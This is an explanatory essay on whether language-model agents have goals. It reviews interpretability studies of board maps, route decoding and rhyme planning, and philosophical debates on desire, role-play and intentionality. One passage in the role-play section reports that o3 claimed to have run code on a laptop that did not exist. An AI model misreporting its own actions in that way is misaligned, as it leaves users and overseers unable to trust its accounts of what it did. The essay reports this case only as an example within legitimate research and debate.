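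The network therefore kept track of the board and used it. But the moves in its training games were random, and training rewarded it for predicting legal moves, not for winning. An agent needs to represent its situation to pursue a goal, but this network represented the board without having any goal in the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and found that they had learned very similar representations of the board. This slightly weakens the objection from Rajcic and Søgaard that two systems may pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes, though a board is much simpler to represent than a goal.

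### A useful key and a useless one

The most direct attempt to look for a goal inside a language model agent is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B try to reach a goal in as few steps as possible on square grids, 7 to 15 cells wide, with varying numbers of walls. Before every move, the model saw the whole grid as text, with one letter for its own position and another for the goal.

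In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. The agent had been instructed to collect the key before going to the door, so this shows that it could carry out a subgoal reliably, but not that it could think of one.

The researchers also removed the door and left the key. The agent then collected the key in only 17 per cent of runs. This is better evidence of a goal than the perfect score, for the same reason that the devaluation test is informative about rats. An agent that fetched keys out of habit would have kept fetching them, but this one mostly stopped when there was no door to open.

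The key still influenced the agent's moves, though. Of the agent's wasteful moves, 75 per cent were towards the key. In a third version, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected it in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent with no interest in keys would presumably have collected it in about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The instructions for these grids also described at length how keys work, which could have made any key seem important.

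### Mistakes that fit the map

To find out what the agent had taken in, the researchers recorded its internal activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict what each cell of the grid contained, and combined the predictions into a map. The map was correct for roughly 70 per cent of cells. The probe tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its single best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

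Some trace of the grid was likely to turn up inside the model, because the grid was in the prompt. A more informative test is whether the decoded map explains the agent's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on that map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were among the best on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

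This may be true, but the 58 per cent supports it less firmly than one might think. The researchers also counted the opposite cases, in which a move was wrong on the map but right on the real grid. For the largest grids, their percentages work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 moves:

| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the real grid | 656 | 131 |
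| Wrong on the real grid | 128 | 85 |

The map accounts for 128 moves that the real grid doesn't, and the real grid accounts for 131 that the map doesn't. If the map showed what the agent believed, those 131 moves would have to be luck, which seems unlikely. Some of the map's blur probably comes from the probe rather than the agent. The agent could also still see the grid as it went on to reason, so it could have corrected a poor first impression.

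Some wrong moves would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. In an open space, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so moving the goal a little can turn a bad move into a good one. The figure was indeed highest, at 88 per cent, on grids with few walls, and fell to 37 per cent in mazes. A useful comparison would be with maps in which the goal is shifted at random by the same distance. Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for uncertainty about positions on the map by counting a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions. This explained more of the agent's moves than the real grid did, but it also made any move more likely to qualify.

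The study therefore shows that misperception could explain many of the mistakes and gives a way to check this, but it doesn't show that misperception caused 58 per cent of them.

### Reading the next five steps

A second decoder tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activity. It had to predict all ten at once. If it had predicted them one by one, it could have guessed each move from the one before and made up a sensible route that the agent never had in mind. With four directions to choose from, the chance of guessing the first N moves correctly is

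0.25^N

The decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent began reasoning and 66 per cent of the time after it had finished, against 25 per cent by chance. For longer sequences of moves, the decoder was more accurate before the reasoning than after. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, against about 0.1 per cent by chance.

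The single-move result supports a modest claim, that the activity contains the coming move. After reasoning this is hardly surprising, since the agent has usually just worked it out in writing. The five-move result sounds more like a plan, because it is some 70 times the chance rate. But routes are not random. People and agents who have just moved right often move right again. If an agent repeated its last move 65 per cent of the time, a decoder that knew only the first move and guessed "the same again" would get five in a row right with probability

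0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.4 per cent

The 65 per cent is invented, and would be too high for a maze, but it shows how a decoder could reach the reported figure without reading a plan. A larger decoder did no better overall than a medium-sized one, which is evidence against the idea that the decoder solved the grids by itself. The activity before reasoning probably contains rough information about the route, but it is less clear whether it contains five separate steps.

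Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the activity affected the agent's choices. They made pairs of small grids with the agent or the goal in a different place, so that the best moves in one were wrong in the other, and copied activity from the agent's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying it at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, but copying it at all layers together did.

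The complete failure is only weak evidence against the idea that the agent uses its map, because the unedited layers still hold the original grid and the network can use it. Li and colleagues had the same problem with Othello. The success is not very informative either, because overwriting all the activity for the grid's text is close to showing the agent a different grid, and nobody doubted that this would change its move. The experiments leave open whether the particular information that the probe reads influences the move.

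### The influence of written reasoning

Some of the same researchers took this up in a follow-up, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They treated a decision as having three ingredients: what the agent believes about its position, how much it values each position it could reach, and how it gets from these to a move. Probes supplied the beliefs. To estimate the values, the researchers worked backwards from the agent's choices, using the same kind of noisy optimiser as MacDermott and colleagues. They could then calculate

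belief–action gap = expected value of the best move, given the belief − expected value of the move the agent made

Suppose we infer from the probe that the agent is 80 per cent sure the goal is on its right and 20 per cent sure it is on its left. If reaching the goal is worth 1, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2. An agent that moves left is not acting on its belief, and the gap in expected value between its move and the best one is 0.6.

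The average gap fell from 0.47 for moves forced before any reasoning to 0.27 for moves made after it. But the decoded beliefs became less precise, with the probe identifying the exact cell 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after. Reasoning therefore seems to help the agent use what it knows more than it makes that knowledge more precise. In three cases the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. However, the estimated values predicted new moves poorly, getting 29 per cent right before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the value estimate fits the later moves better.

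The follow-up's causal experiments were more decisive. Okcu and colleagues paired the grid from one decision with a piece of reasoning from another, and made the model choose a move immediately. It gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that the reasoning had originally led to, and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made on that grid. When the researchers inserted a one-sentence claim that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its first choice, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time even when it had been at least 95 per cent sure. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than pushing it in a random direction.

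In this agent, the written reasoning affects the move far more than any activity the researchers managed to edit. This fits the agent loop, since the model can reread its own text at every token. But when the researchers interrupted the model at many points and had it choose, its preferred move had typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text later announced a choice, the preference had settled around 500 tokens earlier. The text before that point may have implied the choice without naming it, so we can't conclude that the model decided privately and then wrote up its reasons.

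Other decisions form earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes of two reasoning models' internal activity predicted whether they would use a tool, with over 90 per cent accuracy, before either had written a word. Changing that activity affected both the decision and the reasoning that followed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), where a model has to judge whether to intervene, the pattern looks more like the one in the grids. The type of situation is easiest to detect in the model's activity at the start and becomes harder to detect later, while the decision becomes detectable only late. The difference may come from the tasks. A request for a rehearsal room clearly calls for a search, but choosing which room to book requires seeing the options first.

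### Choosing the rhyme first

Poetry provides stronger evidence that something inside a model can direct the steps towards a goal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which suggests that the model, although it writes one word at a time, was already considering rhymes before it began the second line.

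They found it by building a more readable stand-in for part of the network, made of 30 million *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They then tested what these features did in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, a line that had ended with a "peaceful night" now ended with a meadow's "verdant green".

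This is a small example of the first of the four working marks. The model wrote "like a starving" because it planned to end the line with "rabbit", and would have written something else if it had planned to end with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

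Researchers have since looked for the same kind of planning in open models and disagree about how common it is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models. They took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. This changed a line containing "true joy will sing" to one containing "bathed in a golden light". They conclude that this sort of planning is universal, even in models with only a billion weights.

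Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, came to a narrower conclusion because they asked where the information was when the model used it. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could read the coming rhyme, which alone would have suggested that all three models planned there. They then patched the line break with activity from a couplet that rhymed differently. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but patching the last word of the first line worked well. These two models apparently look back at the word they have to rhyme with when they need it and don't use the information at the line break.

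Maar and colleagues intervened at the line break or at the last word before it, whichever worked better. Intervening at the last word may only give the model a different word to rhyme with, without changing a plan.

Under Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition, a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as one about a person who handles financial records, where the model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the model with 14 billion weights did this reliably. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. In couplets, however, the same models usually didn't meet the second condition. The researchers could change the rhyme, but the words leading up to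 it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to predict.

They suggest that prediction training penalizes a network little for failing to plan, because the document supplies the correct "an" whether or not the network anticipated "accountant". A model in reinforcement learning has to continue from its own earlier words, including the bad ones, so it may benefit more from looking ahead. Small models that learned mostly by prediction may therefore be a poor guide to today's agents.

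### A detector that doesn't need to know the goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to build a classifier that could rate how goal-directed a system is without knowing what it wants. They reasoned that a system trained on rare rewards has to look further ahead than one rewarded at every turn. For a way of behaving π, they defined

goal-directedness = P(π, if rewards are rare) ÷ P(π, if rewards are everywhere)

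A ratio well above 1 means the behaviour is more typical of systems trained on rare rewards. To test this on a language model, researchers trained copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of the text and others from a single token picked at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds by their activity, and it still could when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. Copies that had learned from ten tokens fell between the two kinds.

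This probably has little to do with goals. A model that learns from one random token still learns to predict the next token, and has no more distant result to aim at than a model that learns from all of them. The classifier seems to have detected a trace of the training method. A related classifier, for a simple taxi game, failed a more telling test. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of the taxi's moves so that it got stuck in loops, and the classifier's rating of the taxi hardly changed. They describe the work as preliminary and say such classifiers are hard to check because nobody has a set of systems whose goal-directedness is already known.

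### Someone's goal, and one's own

A reader of a detective story may know exactly what the murderer wants without wanting it. Similarly, a network can represent a goal without representing it as its own or pursuing it. Evidence that it does one of these three things may not be evidence that it does the others.

The decoded map shows only that the network represents where the goal is. GPT-OSS-20B would presumably represent the goal cell just as well if it were told to avoid it or to describe the grid to somebody else. An experimenter could test this by keeping the grid fixed and changing the instruction, so that the agent must reach the cell, avoid it, or predict the route of a robot trying to reach it. The probe would then have to decode what the agent is supposed to do about the cell rather than the cell's location. The third instruction matters because a good prediction of the robot's route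 contains the same steps as a plan for the agent to reach the cell itself.

If such a probe worked, patching could test whether the activity it reads also affects what the agent does. If copying that activity from the first version into the second sent the agent to the cell it was told to avoid, that would be good evidence of an internal state that works as the agent's own goal.

The network may have no separate label that marks a goal as its own. The "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen found represent the word and are not specific to planning. The "green" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise responds to the word in many contexts. "Green" was a target in the poems because the feature was active at the line break, where it could shape the words that followed. Lindsey and colleagues found that injecting it at any other point had no effect. On this evidence, a result may become a model's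 own target through the way the network uses its representation, which a probe alone can't reveal.

The rhyme experiments come closest to showing that a model's representation of a result guides its behavior, but that result is a single word less than a line ahead. The choir's agent has to keep taking the piano into account across dozens of web pages. The request stays in its prompt, but the network still has to connect the word "piano" in the request to the decision to look for an equipment list. Nobody has yet traced that connection in an agent doing a task this long.

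## Does the model want the result, or imitate someone who does?

Even if researchers traced the word "piano" from the secretary's request, through the network, to the decision to look for an equipment list, some philosophers would deny that the agent wanted a room with a piano. They might say that it was imitating someone who wanted one, that only the secretary wanted anything, or that nothing inside such a machine is about pianos. Others would say that the agent plainly wanted the room, and that nobody had to look inside it to find out. These views answer several different questions, though people tend to treat them as rival answers to one.

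### Guessing the next car

Richard Sutton bluntly denied that language models have goals in a September 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Sutton thinks intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a system without goals merely behaves. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton replied. "It doesn't change the world." The model predicts the tokens that arrive without influencing them. Similarly, someone who guesses the colour of the next car on a road may become very good at it, but the guesses don't affect the cars' colours.

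Sutton added that a system without a goal has no right or wrong thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. In an ordinary conversation, the model gets no signal of whether its reply was right, and if something unexpected then happens, the model doesn't change. Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem often notices that its approach is failing and tries another. But Sutton meant a lasting change in the network, and switching approaches during a problem doesn't produce one.

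Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He allowed that in mathematics models "can have a goal to find the proof", and that people in some way give them that goal.

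This is a significant concession. A proof is a result that the model can reach or fail to reach, and so is a confirmed booking. Developers now also reward agents for reaching such results, which supplies the standard of right and wrong that Sutton found missing. His remaining objection is that the network learns nothing lasting from the karate class. That is a real limitation, but it concerns learning rather than wanting. A woman with severe amnesia may still want a cup of coffee even if she can't form new lasting memories.

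Sutton's objection therefore counts against prediction itself, but Scott Alexander argues that it doesn't count against a system trained by prediction, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Like Soares, he compares training to evolution, but he uses the comparison to separate what shaped a system from what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander draws a closer parallel with predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensation and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If that theory is right, people are also products of prediction, and nobody concludes that predicting is all they do.

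His best example is a true next-token prediction task, in which Claude decides where a line of text should break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on curves in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training for prediction had therefore produced something like a method of measurement.

Alexander's reply rebuts an argument against models having goals, but it doesn't show that they have them. Learning to predict text might have given a model sophisticated mechanisms without giving it any goals. To answer Sutton's objection directly, researchers would have to show that an agent responds to what happens, even when that response differs from what a writer would probably have put next. They could make the usual next step fail for a reason no one has written about, and see whether the agent settles on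 whatever works.

### An actor at the safe

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues attribute what looks like wanting in a chatbot conversation to a character. They distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the software that samples its output, from the characters it can produce. They think it is inappropriate to ascribe goals to a dialogue agent. A character can appear to have goals if the role play is convincing enough, but the agent never acts for itself. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no real self behind the character with aims of its own.

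They also acknowledge that once a model playing a role can send emails or use other tools, the difference between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". An actor who plays a burglar opens a prop safe. If he went to a bank and got a real safe open at the third attempt, he would have broken into it even if he had stayed in character throughout.

Still, the comparison with acting suggests a useful test. An actor playing a burglar is trying to be convincing, while a real burglar is after the money. These aims usually call for the same actions, but not always. An assistant that is only playing a part can stop once it says it has booked a room, even if the venue has no record of the booking. o3 did something similar when it reported running code on a laptop that didn't exist. An agent that looks for a confirmation, finds none and tries again has done more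 than the part requires. Researchers could make the difference easier to see by presenting the secretary's request as part of a farce in which every booking goes wrong. An agent that mainly continues the scene should start to bungle the task, while one that wants the room should still book it, even if it jokes about it afterwards.

A defender of the role-play view could answer that a good enough imitation of a careful secretary would also check for a confirmation. That is true, but it weakens the contrast between imitating and wanting. Copying the steps that secretaries usually take won't get a room when a karate class is in the way. To imitate someone who reliably gets results, a system has to choose steps because they lead to those results, which is all that having a goal in the general sense requires. The imitation might still lack something else, such as any feeling of pleasure at getting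 the studio.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) attributes the pretence to the people who use a chatbot rather than to the machine. Most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's words mean nothing, because they require a speaker who intends to communicate, a speaker who follows a convention and could have done otherwise, or the right causal link between words and things. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory proposes that the words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe, just as a banana can serve as a dagger on stage, whatever the farmer who grew it had in mind. People can also learn real facts through make-believe, as when they are told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot.

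Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, a simple early chatbot that played a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who had watched him write the program, but she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. This alarmed Weizenbaum, who took it as a sign of delusional thinking. On Mallory's account, she could imagine she was talking to a therapist while believing she was typing to a program.

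Mallory offers the theory only for the chatbots of the time, and it concerns what their words mean. If we extended it to goals, a user who says that the agent "wants a piano" would be making a move in the game. This seems plausible for ELIZA. It works less well for the choir's agent, because a stage banana can't cut bread, while the agent's commands reserved an actual studio. The user's imagination doesn't explain why the agent issued those commands and no others. Mallory also distinguishes what a system's words mean from what its insides represent, since a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech is meaningless. Similarly, a goal could guide an agent's steps even if every sentence the agent wrote were meaningless.

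### The library and Marion Starlight

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, cultural technologies that pass on what people have thought without thinking themselves. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop the comparison into a position they call bibliotechnism, which explicitly adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

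Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending it. A photocopier has no knowledge of Shakespeare, but a photocopied page of his biography still refers to him, because whoever wrote the original was referring to him. New sentences are harder to explain this way. They imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its collection, giving "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false and perhaps completely new, but it still means something because its words and structure come from sentences that people wrote.

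New names are hard to explain if a language model is like a library, which has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved with the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did invent it, the name couldn't have inherited its reference from earlier use. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name has to intend it to refer to something, so a model could introduce one only if it had intentions.

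A bibliotechnist might look for the missing intention in the people around the model. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

- **The people who rated its answers in training.** Models that never had this training can probably coin names too.
- **Its developers.** A thermometer's maker can intend every reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anyone.
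- **The user.** The same prompt could have come from a program that strings words together at random.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising suggestion, but it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and gave it only on nights before rain, its hearers would learn about the next day's weather although the frog had said nothing.

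Wheeler (2025) has since defended an answer close to the second in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. He argues that the names a model uses are not connected to human chains of communication, but that its output can still have meaning and truth-value through design intention. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

The coined names are fairly weak evidence of desires. They count only if we accept a particular theory of naming, and at most they show an intention to name someone. The comparison with a library faces a plainer difficulty with goals, because a library full of books about booking rooms won't notice a karate class. A bibliotechnist could say that the model is passing on the know-how of the many people who noticed such things and wrote about them. That is probably true, but it is also true of anyone who learned a job from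 a manual. A coined method would be the practical equivalent of a coined name, and would count as evidence here. The comparison with a library gains support if agents reach results only by routes that are common in their training text, and loses support if they regularly find routes that nobody had recorded.

### Where the choosing would have to happen

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. A language model can reply differently to the same prompt because each token is drawn at random, which may look like choosing between alternatives. But a person who chooses acts for reasons, regards the act as her own and can answer for it.

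Keshet argues that wanting a result requires *intrinsic intentionality*, which means that a person's thoughts are about things for the person who has them. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake. Keshet argues that language models, like thermometers, lack intrinsic intentionality. He includes reasoning models because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score, and never recognise one consideration as a better reason than another. Keshet concludes that models can't bear moral responsibility, which stays with the people who design, deploy and use them.

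The point about randomness is correct, but it doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Engineers can set the software to take the most probable token every time, and the choir's agent could still reject a library room that holds 18. If anything in the system favours rooms with pianos, it affects the probabilities as the network calculates them, before a token is drawn. Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is also true only of the prediction stage. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from attempts it has sampled itself.

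Keshet could accept all of this, since his conclusion is about responsibility. Rats pursue food, and nobody puts them on trial for it.

Part of Keshet's case can be tested. He allows that free will may consist in responding to reasons and owning one's actions, but denies that models do either. His example is a model that insists on keeping promises in one conversation and justifies breaking them in another. Researchers could show a model both statements and see whether it reconciles them, and whether it then sticks to its answer when doing so makes a task harder. It is less clear what could count for or against intrinsic intentionality. Keshet says that neither successful prediction from the intentional stance nor the right functional organisation would establish it, which seems to rule out most observable evidence.

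### Two accounts of desire

Philosophers who think a model may really want a result usually rely on one of two accounts of desire. According to *interpretationism*, which grew partly out of Dennett's intentional stance, a system has desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such an explanation by its accuracy, the range of situations it covers, and how easy it is to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing unless we can tell independently when the apple wants to. The hypothesis that someone wants coffee is better because it predicts that she will lose interest after several cups and may want more tomorrow. A list of stock replies explains ELIZA's behaviour, especially its mistakes, better than desires do, even though ELIZA might fool someone for an hour.

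Desires can explain behavior well even if they don't explain all of it. People shiver and misspeak for reasons unrelated to what they want, but they still have desires. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have some evidence that language models have desires. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or high intelligence; on many theories, even sardines have desires.

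According to *representationalism*, a desire is an inner state that represents a result and plays the right part in causing behaviour. The two accounts often agree, but they rely on different evidence. When experiments showed that the *Portia* spider follows a rule about horizontal lines, an interpretationist could stop saying that it planned its route, because the rule predicted its movements better. A representationalist would say that the spider never had a plan, because nothing inside it represented the route.

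### Strong on representation, unsettled on action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein apply both accounts to language models. They first ask whether the models represent the world. Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so Goldstein and Levinstein take one condition from each of five theories and argue that models meet them all.

| Condition | Evidence |
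|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board from a network's activity |
| Those states cause behaviour | Changing the activity changes the output |
| They support sensible reasoning | Models seem to use internal models of a situation to work out what follows |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | The relations between a model's representations of colours and directions match the real ones |
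| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps whatever improves the predictions |

Models can learn general methods as well as memorise. A small network learning a kind of clock arithmetic at first scored perfectly on the sums in its training data and badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through that data, it had learned a general method, and further training then removed what it had memorised.

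All this supports the claim that models represent things, but it doesn't show that they want anything, because a system might represent the world in detail and still act too haphazardly to have desires. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether models have stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence on this question inconclusive.

Some doubt that a model which only produces text can really act. One reply is that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires, and another is that some models now control robot arms. There is also evidence from an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The older ChatGPT model in that study tended to make more generous offers after it had played the responder. Coding agents are better evidence, because they break a job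 into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein then give three reasons for caution about such agents. First, users set the agents' goals. Second, each session starts from nothing, so an agent builds up no lasting set of beliefs. Third, prediction training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape what an agent does, which may leave it with a mix of tendencies that don't fit together rather than a coherent set of desires.

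The first two reasons matter less for goals in the general sense. A waiter has the goal of bringing the soup even though a customer set it, and wanting a cup of coffee is a goal even though the desire rarely lasts more than an hour. The third reason is more serious, because a patchwork might not pursue any result for long. This problem is closely related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. If a slightly different wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to one end.

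They suggest two answers. Each session might count as a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to finish a poem. Or all sessions might share one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, in which case a model that contradicts itself would be lying, not confused. The two answers predict different behavior when the model plays chess against a user who would clearly enjoy winning more than losing. If the session is a separate agent that wants to win, it should keep trying to, but if it wants to please the user, it should find a way to lose.

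Goldstein and Levinstein call for tests of how well a model's strategy holds up when the prompt changes. The experiments on goal drift are tests of this kind, and newer models generally did better than older ones, at least with goals they had been given. There is much less evidence that models keep stable goals that nobody gave them. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model.

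### The Valentine's party

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had defended the bolder conclusion that agents like the residents of Smallville have desires according to almost every theory the paper considers. Their example is a resident whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions in its plans.

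An interpretationist can point out that little besides the party would connect so many conversations. A representationalist can point to the agent's memory, which contained a written sentence stating the goal. The sentence had a meaning that events could satisfy or not, and it helped cause the behaviour. Philosophers have long debated whether thought takes place in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents' language of thought is English.

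This conclusion is a little hasty, because a sentence in a file that begins "You desire" is only a label until something acts on it. The same words in a short story would not lead to a party. A researcher could easily test what the sentence does by deleting it and seeing whether the invitations stop, or by telling the agent that someone else has already arranged the party. If the agent then invited people to a second party, it would probably be imitating a keen host rather than trying to make sure a party happened.

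Two of the theories Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss lead to a different answer, because they tie desire to experience. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system that feels nothing desires nothing. The other theory adapts the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief. On this theory, fully desiring something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, and a system with only the other dispositions is a borderline case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone might do her duty without any pleasure in it, and that we could recognise what visiting aliens wanted before we knew whether they were conscious.

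They also take up Chris Heathwood's distinction between wanting something in a behavioural sense and being genuinely attracted to it. Suppose a man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't care to listen. He wants the radios on in the behavioural sense, but Heathwood would say that getting his way does him no good, because the result doesn't appeal to him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as attracted to a result if it came to want it by reasoning from its basic aims, which would exclude compulsion and habit. Others will think that attraction has to feel like something. On either view, the man has a goal in the general sense, provided that he turns the radios on because he is after that result and would find another switch if one were broken.

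### Playing the chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also starts from an interpretationist account, because he thinks it gives chatbots the best chance of counting as having beliefs and desires. He ends up crediting them with only one desire. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where Balzac married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that the bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see the place should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by crediting the chatbot with a belief about the wedding. By the same reasoning, it has millions of other beliefs. In another trial, though, it said the wedding was in Paris.

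Frankish concludes that chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires. Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People inform and warn one another because they are social animals who depend on cooperation. A chatbot has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to think it wants to inform or warn anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for fun or glory. The simplest assumption that still predicts the computer's moves is that it wants to play chess. Similarly, a chatbot wants to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and must produce a reply that is suitably informative, true, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session, perhaps by asking for verse.

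Frankish also rejects Patel's suggestion that the model's goal is to predict the next word. He argues that we would have to attribute extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words to the model before we could predict anything it does, and that our predictions would be no better than if we treated it as a designed object.

This is an attractive account of a chatbot that only chats. Frankish argues that it doesn't apply to people because what they say is part of a much larger pattern of behavior, which we can't predict without crediting them with more desires. What an agent with tools says is also part of a larger pattern, though not as large as a person's. We can predict that the choir's agent will look for an equipment list if we assume it wants a room with a piano, but not if we assume only that it wants to reply cooperatively, since an honest message saying that the church hall was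 taken would also have been a good move in the chat game.

Frankish might answer that the secretary's request changed the rules for that session, so the agent wants the room only in order to play well. Getting the room would then be a subgoal, as getting the beans was for the coffee robot, and a subgoal is still a goal. The dispute would be about why the agent has that subgoal. An experimenter could investigate this by giving the agent two ways to finish, one that secures the room without any message to the secretary and one that produces an excellent message but no room.

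Frankish thinks people also have "superdesires", which are commitments to treat some outcome as a goal in conscious reasoning. A child deciding what she wants is forming one. An agent that writes "must have a piano" in its notes and later reasons from that note does something similar. Frankish would call the resemblance superficial, because people make such commitments in light of their needs as living creatures, and a chatbot has no such needs.

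### What the disputes are about

Several of these arguments could be entirely correct, and the choir's agent would still have a goal in the general sense. One way to sort them is to ask whether accepting an argument would change what we expect the agent to do when the church hall is already taken.

| Question | Does it affect goals in the general sense? |
|---|---|
| Can the system act on the world and respond to what happens? (Sutton) | Yes |
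| Do its steps follow the result or the script? (role play) | Yes |
| Can it find a route that nobody has written down? (cultural technology) | Yes, in unfamiliar situations |
| Does one result govern its steps when the wording changes? (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Yes |
| Is its goal to get the room or to reply well? (Frankish) | It affects which goal the system has |
| Do its words have literal meaning, and can it coin a name? (Mallory, Lederman and Mahowald) | No |
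| Are its states about anything for the system itself, and can it answer for what it does? (Keshet) | No |
| Does it feel pleasure or attraction? (the hedonic theory, Heathwood) | No |

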